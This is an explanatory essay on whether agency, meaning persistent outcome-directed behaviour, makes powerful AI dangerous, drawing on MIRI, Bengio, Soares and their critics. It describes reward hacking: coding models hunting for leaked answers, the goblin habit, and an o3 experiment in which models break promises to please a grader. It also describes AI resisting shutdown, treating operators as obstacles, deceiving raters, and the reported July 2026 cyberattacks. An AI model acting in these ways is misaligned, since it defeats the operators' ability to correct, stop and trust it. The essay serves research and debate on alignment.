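# Agency as the source of danger in powerful AI

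## What the claim says and what it means by agency

Writers on AI safety use "agency" to mean selecting outputs for the outcomes they lead to, and adjusting those outputs when something gets in the way so that the outcome still comes about. Some researchers regard agency as the main source of danger in powerful AI. They think a very capable system becomes dangerous when its outputs steer events toward a particular result and keep doing so while people, including its designers, try to prevent that result. The idea grew out of early writing on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything). It now shapes arguments about which systems companies should build and which ones governments should restrict.

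The claim has two parts, and one can hold without the other. The first is selection, in which a process favours some outputs over others because of what they lead to. A chess program picks a move because it leads toward checkmate, while a random-number generator produces its next number regardless of what follows. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes the most explicit form, in which a system does X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. Selection can also happen during training and produce a system that does the useful thing without forecasting anything.

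The other part is about persistence, the degree to which a system still reaches an outcome after something blocks its usual way. A satnav that finds another route when a road is closed persists, at least against closed roads, while one that computes a single route and stops giving directions at the closure has selected for an outcome without persisting.

### The blender

People can talk about a machine's goals based on how it behaves, without settling whether machines can want anything. Nate Soares illustrates this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) with an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out the oranges in its jar, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into an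 outlet, people might start to talk about its goals, even without any theory of what was going on inside it.

Both blenders exist to blend fruit, but they respond differently to obstacles. The ordinary one blends whatever is in the jar and stops when someone pulls the plug. The imagined one meets two obstacles, the wrong fruit and no power, and takes a different action to get past each. Those actions share only the outcome they lead to, so that outcome is the best guide to what the blender will do next. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and does not claim that the AI's internal states resemble human desire. MIRI's *The Problem* likewise defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, with or without emotions. Someone convinced that no computer will ever feel anything can therefore accept the whole claim.

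The definition excludes some things that look goal-directed. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that finds whatever appears blue and shoots it with a laser. An onlooker might say that it is minimising the amount of blue, but it is only running that one rule, and if the laser broke, the program would not search for another way to get rid of blue. The robot and a true minimiser of blue could behave identically while the laser works, so an onlooker would need to see how they respond to an obstacle to tell them apart.

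There are many degrees of agency between the robot and the crawling blender. *The Road to Wanting*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, places wasps above thermostats because wasps can deal with a wider range of problems. It suggests that evolution kept producing animals that act as though they want things because general strategies work against more kinds of obstacle. Similar definitions exist outside AI safety. *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes goal-directed systems in nature as those that compensate for disturbances to hold to an end state. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* names persistence and adaptation as the two classical criteria, though it counts a change of goal as adaptation if the change keeps the system coherent. Yudkowsky and Soares mean something stricter, that the system changes its methods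 but keeps pursuing the same outcome.

### Accidents, opponents and operators

Anything that blocks the outcome counts as interference, but its source matters a great deal. An accident is an obstacle nobody intended, such as a missing file or a crashed server. An opponent, such as the other player in a chess game, blocks the outcome deliberately and has no authority over the system. The operator is the person or organisation entitled to instruct, correct or stop the system, and interferes by changing its goal, retraining it or switching it off.

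Persistence against accidents and opponents is much of what customers pay for, and it doesn't reduce the operator's control. Stockfish, the leading chess program, keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and MIRI points out that it changes its plans at once when someone obstructs them. But a user can close Stockfish in the middle of a game, and the program won't resist, because it searches only over moves on the board.

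Persistence against the operator is more serious, because people repair every other fault by correcting the system. A badly chosen goal is an annoyance while someone can still stop the system and change the goal. Once the system resists being stopped, the bad goal stays in place, along with every mistake nobody has noticed yet.

Soares and MIRI doubt that a highly capable system would treat these sources of interference differently. MIRI argues that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. Soares tells the reader who tries to shut such a system down that "you're just another wrench" in the works. Both predict that a system that persists against some kinds of obstacles will persist against others. This does not follow from the definition, because a system could in principle get around every accident and every opponent and still stop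 when its operator tells it to. Researchers call a system that accepts correction and shutdown corrigible.

Existing scales tend to blur the difference between a system that withstands accidents or attacks and one that resists its owner. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, reproduces a scale that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. The lowest grade is for systems that abandon tasks immediately, the next is for systems that keep going for two or three steps, and the top is for systems that are "robust to adversarial or high-noise perturbations". Noise is accidental, but an adversary could be a hacker or the system's owner, so a top score doesn't show whether the system would resist its owner, which is what an operator would most want to know.

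### How a language model comes to act

Most of the systems now under dispute are built on language models, which developers train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network processes enormous quantities of text and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of numerical weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues a text roughly as the people who wrote its training text would have.

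*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to report the right probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. According to the paper, a purely pretrained language model is like the unweighted classifier and is not yet goal-directed.

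Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model produces answers or whole courses of action, human raters or an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, language models usually become goal-directed through reinforcement learning from human feedback together with instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses. The trained network implements a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. A policy can plan explicitly, like a chess program that searches through a tree of moves, or only implicitly, like a chess network that proposes a strong move in a single step.

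A trained model by itself only turns text into text. To make it act, developers add a scaffold, which is software that writes the goal into the model's input, passes the output to tools such as a browser or a command line, feeds the results back, and runs the model again. Bengio and colleagues observe that a scaffold can produce goal-directed behaviour even from a model trained without reinforcement learning, because a model given a goal writes what a person with that goal would presumably have written. The model and scaffold together can therefore have agency even when the model alone shows little of it.

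### Agents, autonomy and intelligence

Companies sell this combination of model, tools and repeated turns as an "AI agent", but that label is a poor guide to whether a system has agency in the sense the claim intends. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) carefully defines the engineering sense as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, with bounded resources, in an incompletely specified environment that includes humans. "Persistent" here refers largely to staying in operation, which makes a system awkward to upgrade or audit.

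The engineering and safety senses overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contrasts a tool, which carries out an instruction such as "send this email", with an agent, which pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction". An agent of this kind has more room to work around obstacles. But a shopping assistant that gives up at the first failed login has almost no persistence, even though it is an AI agent by any vendor's standard. Stockfish is very persistent within a chess game, and nobody markets it as an agent.

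Autonomy, meaning work without supervision, is also different from agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists goal-directedness and autonomy as separate dimensions along which agents vary. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, checks the dust level and switches itself on and off. It can run unattended for weeks, but a closed door stops it. Conversely, a coding system could need permission for every command and still not be low in agency, if it responded to each refusal by proposing another way to reach the result its operator had just ruled out.

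In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) call agency the source of behaviours such as deception and resistance to shutdown. They too separate independent operation from goal persistence, and they add preference rigidity, which is how far a system keeps the same preferences from task to task. For critical infrastructure, they suggest a system with little independence and high persistence, to make it reliable. That seems sensible if the system persists through burst pipes and power cuts, but much less so if it also persists when an engineer tries to shut it down.

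Boddy and Joseph want to keep agency separate from intelligence, and they complain that benchmarks for AI agents mix the two. A high score on a long task may reflect better reasoning or a greater tendency to keep going. The two are easy to separate at the extremes. A pretrained model can contain a vast amount of knowledge without selecting for any outcome, and a thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees with almost no knowledge. Between these extremes, the separation is less clean than Boddy and Joseph would like, because overcoming hard obstacles takes ability, and a weak system may fail to persist only because it can't find a way around them.

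Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. This definition includes intelligence, which Boddy and Joseph exclude, and that affects what Bengio and colleagues mean when they call agency dangerous.

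### Three strengths of the claim

"Agency is the source of the danger" can mean that agency is necessary for an AI catastrophe, that it is sufficient for one under certain conditions, or that it contributes more than anything else. Each version needs different evidence.

If agency is *necessary*, no AI catastrophe happens without it, and developers could remove the danger by building capable systems that lack it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best-known defender of this version, and he proposes to build such a system. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three of goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Their claim covers only humans losing control of AI, and they grant that a malicious user could get help with a biological weapon from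 a non-agentic system. A single plausible catastrophe without an agentic AI would refute the broad version but not theirs.

The claim that agency is *sufficient* for danger assumes that the system is also very capable and has a wrong goal. Stockfish, a chess engine, pursues its goal as relentlessly as any existing system and threatens nobody. Grey and Segerie write that agency "isn't inherently risky" until it combines with other capabilities, such as deception. MIRI's researchers defend the conditional claim and expect both conditions to hold by default. This is a large part of why MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. A counterexample would be a very capable system with a wrong goal that overcomes accidents and opponents but still lets its operator correct it.

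The most modest version of the claim is that agency is the largest of several contributors to the danger. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, takes this view, arguing that an AI that steers toward a bad state of the world is far more dangerous than one that does damage only as a side effect or by accident. Counterexamples can't settle this version. Testing it requires comparing probabilities, most of which are currently guesses.

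Bengio and MIRI agree about the danger but disagree about whether anyone can avoid it. MIRI considers goal-oriented behaviour very close to necessary for superintelligence because long and difficult tasks require it. Bengio thinks developers can get most of the benefits without it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews a model by Eric Drexler that gives another reason to doubt MIRI's position. Drexler suggests that superintelligence may arrive as a collection of narrow, task-specific services, with no general agent among them.

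Other critics dispute the account of the danger or the concept of agency. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not any system goes rogue. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer models the system and describes its goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) holds that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. The blender example addresses part of that last objection, since the claim never required a will. But it doesn't rule out that a model which appears to resist shutdown is only continuing a familiar kind of story, and only experiments can address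 that possibility.

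## How a system's outputs come to be selected for their effects

A system can come to favour outputs for their effects in at least four ways. It may search through possible actions before taking one. Its developers may have trained it with rewards. It may imitate people who chose their words for their effects. The software around it may test its attempts and discard the failures. A coding agent on sale in 2026 typically combines the last three. A chess engine is the easiest example to start with, because its selection is directly visible.

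### Searching before acting

Stockfish chooses a move by working out where each one leads. It considers each legal move, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side produces about 1.5 million sequences. No computer can follow every sequence to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and assigns a value to each position there. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, a neural network can supply this value instead of an older formula that experts built by hand from chess concepts.

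The program then works backwards from those values. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and it takes the best option on its own turns. Suppose move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after the best reply. If it then finds one reply to move B that leaves it a pawn behind, it can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, saves a lot of work without changing the result. *General terms*, a glossary in Stockfish's documentation, describes riskier shortcuts, such as skipping quiet moves that rarely improve a position. The program repeats the search, deeper each time, and when its time runs out it plays the first move of the best line it has found.

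A chess engine such as Stockfish selects moves for their outcomes, though people dispute whether it has goals. If the opponent plays something unexpected, the engine searches again from the resulting position, even if that position is new to it. It still relies on training to tell good positions from bad ones. Stockfish's developers trained the network in version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions.

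### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning selects outputs before anyone uses the system. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then pushes the probability of each attempt's steps up or down according to its score. In a simple version, the strength of the push is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. If two of eight attempts pass a test and score 1 while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

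Bengio and colleagues describe this training as a search for a policy that maximises total expected future reward. The training algorithm carries out the search, which ends when training does. The resulting policy tends to do whatever earned reward during training. It can act as if it were seeking reward even when no reward is coming, and without comparing any outcomes while it runs.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers without the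 Nerdy prompt, partly, OpenAI thinks, because developers reused the models' own outputs as training data. The higher scores during training are enough to explain the habit, without supposing that the models were trying to bring about more goblins.

### Imitating people who have goals

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, but people wrote most of the text, usually to achieve something. For example, a tenant who writes to a landlord to get a deposit back cites the contract, sets a deadline and leaves out insults, because such a letter is more likely to succeed. A model that has learned to predict these letters will also cite the contract and set a deadline, reproducing features that tenants chose for their effect.

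Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may infer from the context what kind of person is writing and what that person would want, and then produce words that serve that goal, even if the prompt doesn't state it. Developers try to evoke a benevolent character, but they can't foresee every context in which people will use the model.

Imitation also reproduces the ways people give up. After two letters of request have been refused, the most probable third letter may be a resigned one, so a pure imitator should be about as persistent as the people it imitates. It can still be more capable than any one person, because Bengio and colleagues note that a model draws on the writing of a vast number of people, and that tools and fast search can extend its abilities.

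### Proposing, testing and retrying

A scaffold can select among a model's outputs from outside the model. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop that coding agents run. The scaffold keeps adding tool results, such as the outcome of a program's tests, to a history that the model reads, until the model responds without calling a tool.

A system's outputs are selected for their effects when the results of its attempts determine which ones are kept. Suppose a model writes a working fix one time in ten and a test reliably rejects the bad ones. Twenty independent attempts then give an 88 per cent chance of at least one working fix, even though the model is no better at the twentieth attempt than at the first. Real agents usually do better than this because each error message is added to the history, so the model can use it in the next attempt.

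### Old habits and new means

The important difference among these routes is when selection happens. Selection in training compares outcomes in the situations training included and gives the system habits, whereas selection at run time compares outcomes in the system's current situation and so can find a method that nobody rewarded.

Two hypothetical warehouse robots bring parcels to a loading bay. One learned by trial and error to take the main corridor, which was always open during training. The other computes a route from a map. If someone blocks the corridor with pallets, the first robot does whatever its training happened to make likely in that situation, which may be nothing useful, while the second finds the side door. Run-time selection, which the second robot uses, therefore matters more when an obstacle is new, and an operator's attempt to stop a system may well be a new obstacle.

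The division is less clean in practice. Training on enough different obstacles can produce very general habits, such as trying something else after a failure. It can also produce a network that does its own planning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite evidence that some networks plan implicitly, with no search procedure written into their code. A system with no visible search tree may therefore still be selecting outputs at run time.

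Ngo and colleagues also distinguish the objective that developers train a policy on from any goal the policy acquires. On their definition, a policy has goals if it internally represents possible outcomes and which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses both representations to choose actions it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The goblin habit came from a training objective, but it does not require a goal in this sense.

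Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have found evidence that training can go beyond habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a model that merely earns reward from one whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

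A model with a fixed habit would behave much the same in both copies. The version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Later in training, the model's choice depended far more on its information about the grader, and new information alone could change that choice. The experiment doesn't show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

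### Counting selection in bits

Selection can be measured in bits, with each bit halving the number of candidates. Keeping the best of 16 random candidates is 4 bits of selection, because it takes four halvings to get from 16 to 1. In general, keeping the best of *N* candidates is log₂ *N* bits, so keeping the best of 1,024 is 10 bits. Choosing the best of 35 chess moves is slightly more than 5 bits, and doing so for 40 moves in a row is about 205 bits.

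Bits can measure selection both in training and at run time. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning and once in four attempts afterwards. Training has made success 256 times as likely, which is 8 bits of selection. A scaffold that generates four attempts and keeps the best adds another 2 bits.

Results don't improve in proportion to the number of bits. If the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 is about 3.2 above it, so 64 times as many candidates give less than twice the improvement. The result also depends on the pool, since the best of 1,024 hopeless plans probably still won't work.

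The danger of a system depends less on how many bits of selection it applies than on which outcome it selects for and how far that outcome reaches into the world outside the system. One program might write 1,024 limericks and keep the one with the best metre. Another might write 1,024 emails and keep the one most likely to make a stranger transfer money. Each applies 10 bits of selection, but the first selects only for a property of the text, while the second selects for a change in someone else's bank account. Stockfish applies far more selection than either, but only to positions on a chessboard.

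### Bengio's account of modern training

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), combines several of these routes to explain a run of serious incidents, including the July 2026 cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. In his account, a model first absorbs the goals found throughout human writing during pretraining. It then goes through three forms of reinforcement learning. In one, it learns to produce a private chain of thought that helps it reach correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. In "agentic training", it learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. In "alignment training", it is rewarded for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

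Bengio argues that a system trained with rewards behaves as if rewards were still coming after training ends. Some of its goals are vague, because raters approve or disapprove without saying exactly what they want, and because a model can flatter or deceive them. He concludes that such a system approximately searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and that larger models trained for longer search better. He suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

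He writes that words such as "seek" and "try" are "shorthand for a mechanism rather than a claim about consciousness or human-like intent", and compares them to saying that a plant seeks sunlight.

The weakest step in the argument is from training to search. Rewarding a behaviour makes it more common, but as the goblin example shows, this can happen without any search for the best action. Bengio's prediction requires a stronger result, that training produces a system that works out the effects of its actions in new situations. Chains of thought and agentic training plausibly make this more likely, since both reward a model for solving problems it hasn't seen. The o3 experiment also supports him, but only for one line of models and a limited set of tasks. Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses, which seems appropriate given this evidence.

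### When selection favours the wrong outcome

These processes can favour outcomes the developers did not intend, sometimes because the reward measures the wrong thing. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, notes that developers use user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy without doing what the developers wanted.

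A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Bengio and colleagues describe a video game experiment in which a policy earned reward only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the policy ignored it and still went to the end of the level. In a similar game that Ngo and colleagues describe, a policy earned reward for collecting keys and opening boxes with them, and keys were scarce during training. When there were more keys than boxes, the policy kept collecting keys it had no use for. Both policies stayed competent, which makes this kind of error worse than simple failure, because the system may pursue the wrong goal very well.

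Gui provides a recent example of reward hacking. Developers often train coding models on real bugs from public software projects and reward them when their fix passes hidden tests. A fix copied from a later version of the project passes just as well as one the model worked out itself, so if a training environment accidentally contains that later version, training rewards models for looking for it. Gui gave current models 20 hard tasks in an environment from which the answers had been carefully removed. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems and usually after trying to solve the task themselves and getting stuck.

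In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models and found reward hacking rates from zero to 13.9 per cent, with higher rates associated with reinforcement learning. Here too, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Making the environments harder to exploit cut the rate by almost 88 per cent without reducing success at the tasks, so developers can reduce the problem considerably by closing loopholes.

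This behaviour doesn't require a secret agenda. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in August 2026 that it stems from the old problem of machine-learning systems finding shortcuts that technically achieve the goal but violate the designers' intentions. Gui likewise calls the hunt for answers a learned shortcut and not a sign of intelligence. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which supports that reading. But when the models found nothing in one place, they looked in others, so they had at least learned a habit of getting around obstacles.

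## Why pursuing a distant outcome means overcoming obstacles

Developers could try to train away a system's tendency to get around obstacles. Soares and MIRI expect this to make the system less capable, because they think it needs that tendency to finish any long task.

Soares made the argument informally in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, where he apologised for its vagueness and called the point almost a tautology. MIRI restated it in *The Problem* (2025). It has four premises:

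1. A long task in a large and surprising world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish such tasks reliably, a system needs general skill at anticipating obstacles and getting around them.
3. It also needs a disposition to come back to the same target after each obstacle.
4. A system with that skill and that disposition is goal-directed, because its behaviour keeps steering events toward a particular outcome.

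The conclusion is that a system which reliably finishes long tasks is goal-directed, and becomes more so as it gets better at them.

Some people noticed that the language models of 2023 didn't seem to want anything, and asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that those models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing. He thought that not wanting anything and being bad at long tasks were the same fact, so he expected the models to start wanting things as they improved. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later reviewed Soares's post and imagined two people noticing that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own. One, who worries about extinction, is relieved. The other, an investor hoping for an AI that can found and run companies, is disappointed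 and pays people to fix the problem.

### From surprises to goals

Most work in the physical world can be expected to run into unforeseen obstacles. A builder renovating an old house may find a rotten beam behind the plaster and then learn that the supplier of the new beam has gone bankrupt. No plan written at the start could cover every such event. Soares has made this point with chess, where nobody can write down at the start of a game which moves to play. If the opponent has 35 options each time, a plan that covers every sequence of ten replies needs about 2.8 quadrillion branches (35¹⁰). Waiting for each reply before choosing the next move is far easier.

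A task can be long without being very surprising. A mathematician might spend a year on a proof and hit dozens of dead ends, but the axioms stay the same and nobody tries to stop the proof from working. A system could become very good at this kind of work without learning to handle a changed deadline or an uncooperative colleague.

The more obstacles a task contains, the more skilled a system has to be at getting past each one. Suppose a task contains 50 obstacles and a system gets past each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. To finish half the time, it has to get past each obstacle with a probability of about 0.986, or 0.993 if there are 100 obstacles. A system with a fixed list of remedies is unlikely to be this reliable when the obstacles are new. People can make up for some of the missing skill by stepping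 in at the hardest points, but then the system isn't finishing the task by itself.

Soares argues that skill isn't enough, because a system that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach its original one. MIRI says the system must also be disposed to continue "tenaciously", without getting distracted or losing motivation. As evidence that tenacity grows with ability, MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, which did more long-term planning than earlier language models and also acted more tenaciously. That is an impression of one model, but the same pattern fits Gui's coding models, which kept looking for leaked answers after their first search failed.

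The disposition to overcome obstacles doesn't have to be inside the model, since a scaffold can restate the goal at every step, even for a model that would otherwise lose track of it. The disposition can also have limits. A good builder works around a rotten beam or a bankrupt supplier but still stops when the client cancels the job. Finishing long tasks requires persistence against the obstacles they contain, and in most tasks cancellation isn't one of them.

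The last premise is true almost by definition, since it restates the behaviourist sense in which Soares uses "wants". He points to humans, who have kept wanting good meals and friends who admire them through every change in circumstances, including the extinction of the animals they used to hunt. A premise this close to a definition makes the conclusion hard to deny but also less informative than it seems, because calling a system goal-directed in this sense only summarises how it behaves on long tasks.

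### A different target from the one in training

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that although a system has to pursue *some* target robustly to do well at long tasks, this may not be the target that its developers trained it on or asked for. He imagines that aliens watching early humans might have concluded that the humans were trying to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing a messier set of goals that had only coincided with fitness in their original environment. MIRI gives the example of sweet and fatty tastes, which were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

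This claim could be false even if the four premises are true. A system might persist through every obstacle toward exactly the outcome its developers intended, and MIRI says this would be good.

Experiments such as the one with the moved coin support the weaker claim that the two targets *can* differ. Soares and MIRI believe the stronger claim that a highly capable system is very unlikely to end up with the intended goal, and they rely heavily on the comparison with evolution to support it. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both find simple solutions first and then build on them.

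Another weakness of the comparison is that developers can test a model in new situations and retrain it, whereas evolution couldn't inspect early humans' desires and correct those that differed from its "target". Testing helps only if developers think to include a situation in which the intended target and the one the model learned lead to different behaviour, as offering contraceptives would have done for early humans.

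### What a chess engine ignores

Stockfish is MIRI's main example of goal-directed behaviour in an existing system. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, disputes the example, pointing out that a chess program doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes or seek out more games to win. Its training never rewarded such actions, so it can't consider them. It also does nothing to prevent being unplugged. "Trying to win" predicts its moves very well but nothing else about it.

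A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied to the post that the chess example was meant only to answer the many people who insist that AI will never pursue a goal robustly over a long period. A chess program does so for an entire game. The employee had never heard anyone claim that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. On this account, chess programs pursue goals but are safe because they can do so little. A chess move is a pair of squares, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves, ignoring the choice of piece when a pawn is promoted. Someone could list them all in advance and confirm that none would hurt anyone. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰ different ten-token passages, too many for anyone to check one by one.

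The critic answered that the narrowness of the training mattered, not the number of possible outputs. Suppose developers trained a language model to play excellent chess. It could still output any text, including a threat to its opponent. But the critic expects that it would have no desire to win outside the game, because nothing in its training would have rewarded one. At most, it might acquire some search routines useful for other tasks.

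The critic went further and argued that all AI training is somewhat narrow, since no training environment is as complex as the real world. The MIRI employee doubted that dangerous AI would need one that complex. Developers could train AI coders that help build AI scientists, which then help build superintelligence, and there is already a large market for virtual environments for training agents.

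Each side identifies a limit that keeps Stockfish safe. Its small range of outputs restricts the harm it could do, whatever it was pursuing, and its narrow training restricts the kinds of obstacle it works around. Because Stockfish has both limits, we can't use it to tell which one, on its own, would do more to keep a system safe. The critic's prediction is plausible for a language model trained only on chess, but it is less reassuring for the agents that companies now train to write code, browse the web and deal with people, because their training covers a much wider range of obstacles.

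A system can therefore work relentlessly to overcome some obstacles and do nothing about others. To work around an obstacle, it needs to detect the obstacle and have an available action that would affect it, and its training or search has to favour that action. Stockfish meets none of these conditions when someone is about to unplug it. A coding agent on a company's servers might well read a message announcing that someone is about to stop it, and it might have a command that would prevent this. Whether it uses the command then depends on what its training and any search favour, and we can infer little about this from chess programs.

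A commenter on Soares's post raised a dilemma about chess programs. If a chess program counts as wanting to win, then we can't predict how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something in this sense. If it doesn't count, then a system can make long-term plans without wanting anything. Soares can accept that the program wants to win and that this doesn't make it a threat, but he then has to explain why a more general system would treat its operator as an obstacle to overcome, when a good builder doesn't treat the client as one.

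### Changing the target with a prompt

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised a different objection, based on language models, in the comments on Soares's post. If a user asks a good model which action would produce the most of some outcome X, it will suggest one, along with ways around any obstacles. It will do the same for a different outcome Y, so its skill can serve any target. If a scaffold carries out the model's suggestions, the combined system can finish long tasks and overcome obstacles, yet the user can change what it pursues by typing a new prompt.

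Christiano accepted that Soares was free to call this wanting. He objected that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and that most of the argument's force came from "equivocating between definitions of want". He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he attributed this to their training. He argued that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that has consistently gone along with it. He saw no compelling reason to think that the length of the tasks was what mattered.

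Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared such a system to a short-sighted employee with a manager who cares about the long term. The employee thinks only about the current assignment, and the manager keeps changing the assignments so that they add up to a larger result. In the language-model agents of 2023, the scaffold corresponded to the manager. Engineers had written the scaffold and understood it, and they could read the model's intermediate goals in its chain of thought.

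Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended Soares. He agreed that a system like this would be very safe, but said that it would still want things. Soares had claimed only that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo proposed settling that claim first and then arguing about whether people could see and control what the systems wanted. He thought the outlook would be fairly good if developers could keep models' reasoning visible and honest up to human-level AI and beyond, and his own research concerned what would happen if they couldn't.

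Another commenter, trying to make the defenders' case, suggested treating the model and its scaffold as one system. As tasks get harder, developers have a reason to let this system handle more obstacles by itself. It could become dangerous even if no one has trained a network with its own goals.

Kokotajlo's reply preserves Soares's main claim but makes it much less alarming, because a system doesn't persist against an operator who can replace its target at will. To conclude that an AI capable of long tasks will treat its operator as an obstacle, Soares also needs his second claim, that training leaves the system with a target that a new prompt doesn't replace.

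Greenblatt said this would become more likely, and his reassurance would fail, if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that training, and less from imitating people or from a carefully engineered scaffold. Bengio's account of modern training shows that developers have moved a long way in this direction since 2023, and the o3 experiment showed that a model's information about its grader can outweigh an explicit promise. The objection is therefore weaker than it was, though users can still give an ordinary commercial model a new task whenever they like. They usually do so after the previous task has ended. A harder test would be to change the instructions halfway through a long task, when obeying the new ones would prevent the original outcome.

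### Three ways the conclusion could fail

In his review, Byrnes accepted the link between long tasks and goals but called it obvious and already familiar. He voted strongly against including Soares's post in a collection of the forum's best writing from 2023, partly because it ignored the main reasons for hope, of which he listed three.

An AI could want to reach a distant outcome and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as many people do. If the second desire were strong enough, the AI would follow it whenever the two conflicted. A coding agent of this kind would work hard to make a program pass its tests but would refuse to delete the tests. But Soares's claim about wrong targets applies to this desire too. Developers who reward integrity may end up with an AI whose desire resembles integrity only in the situations they thought to include.

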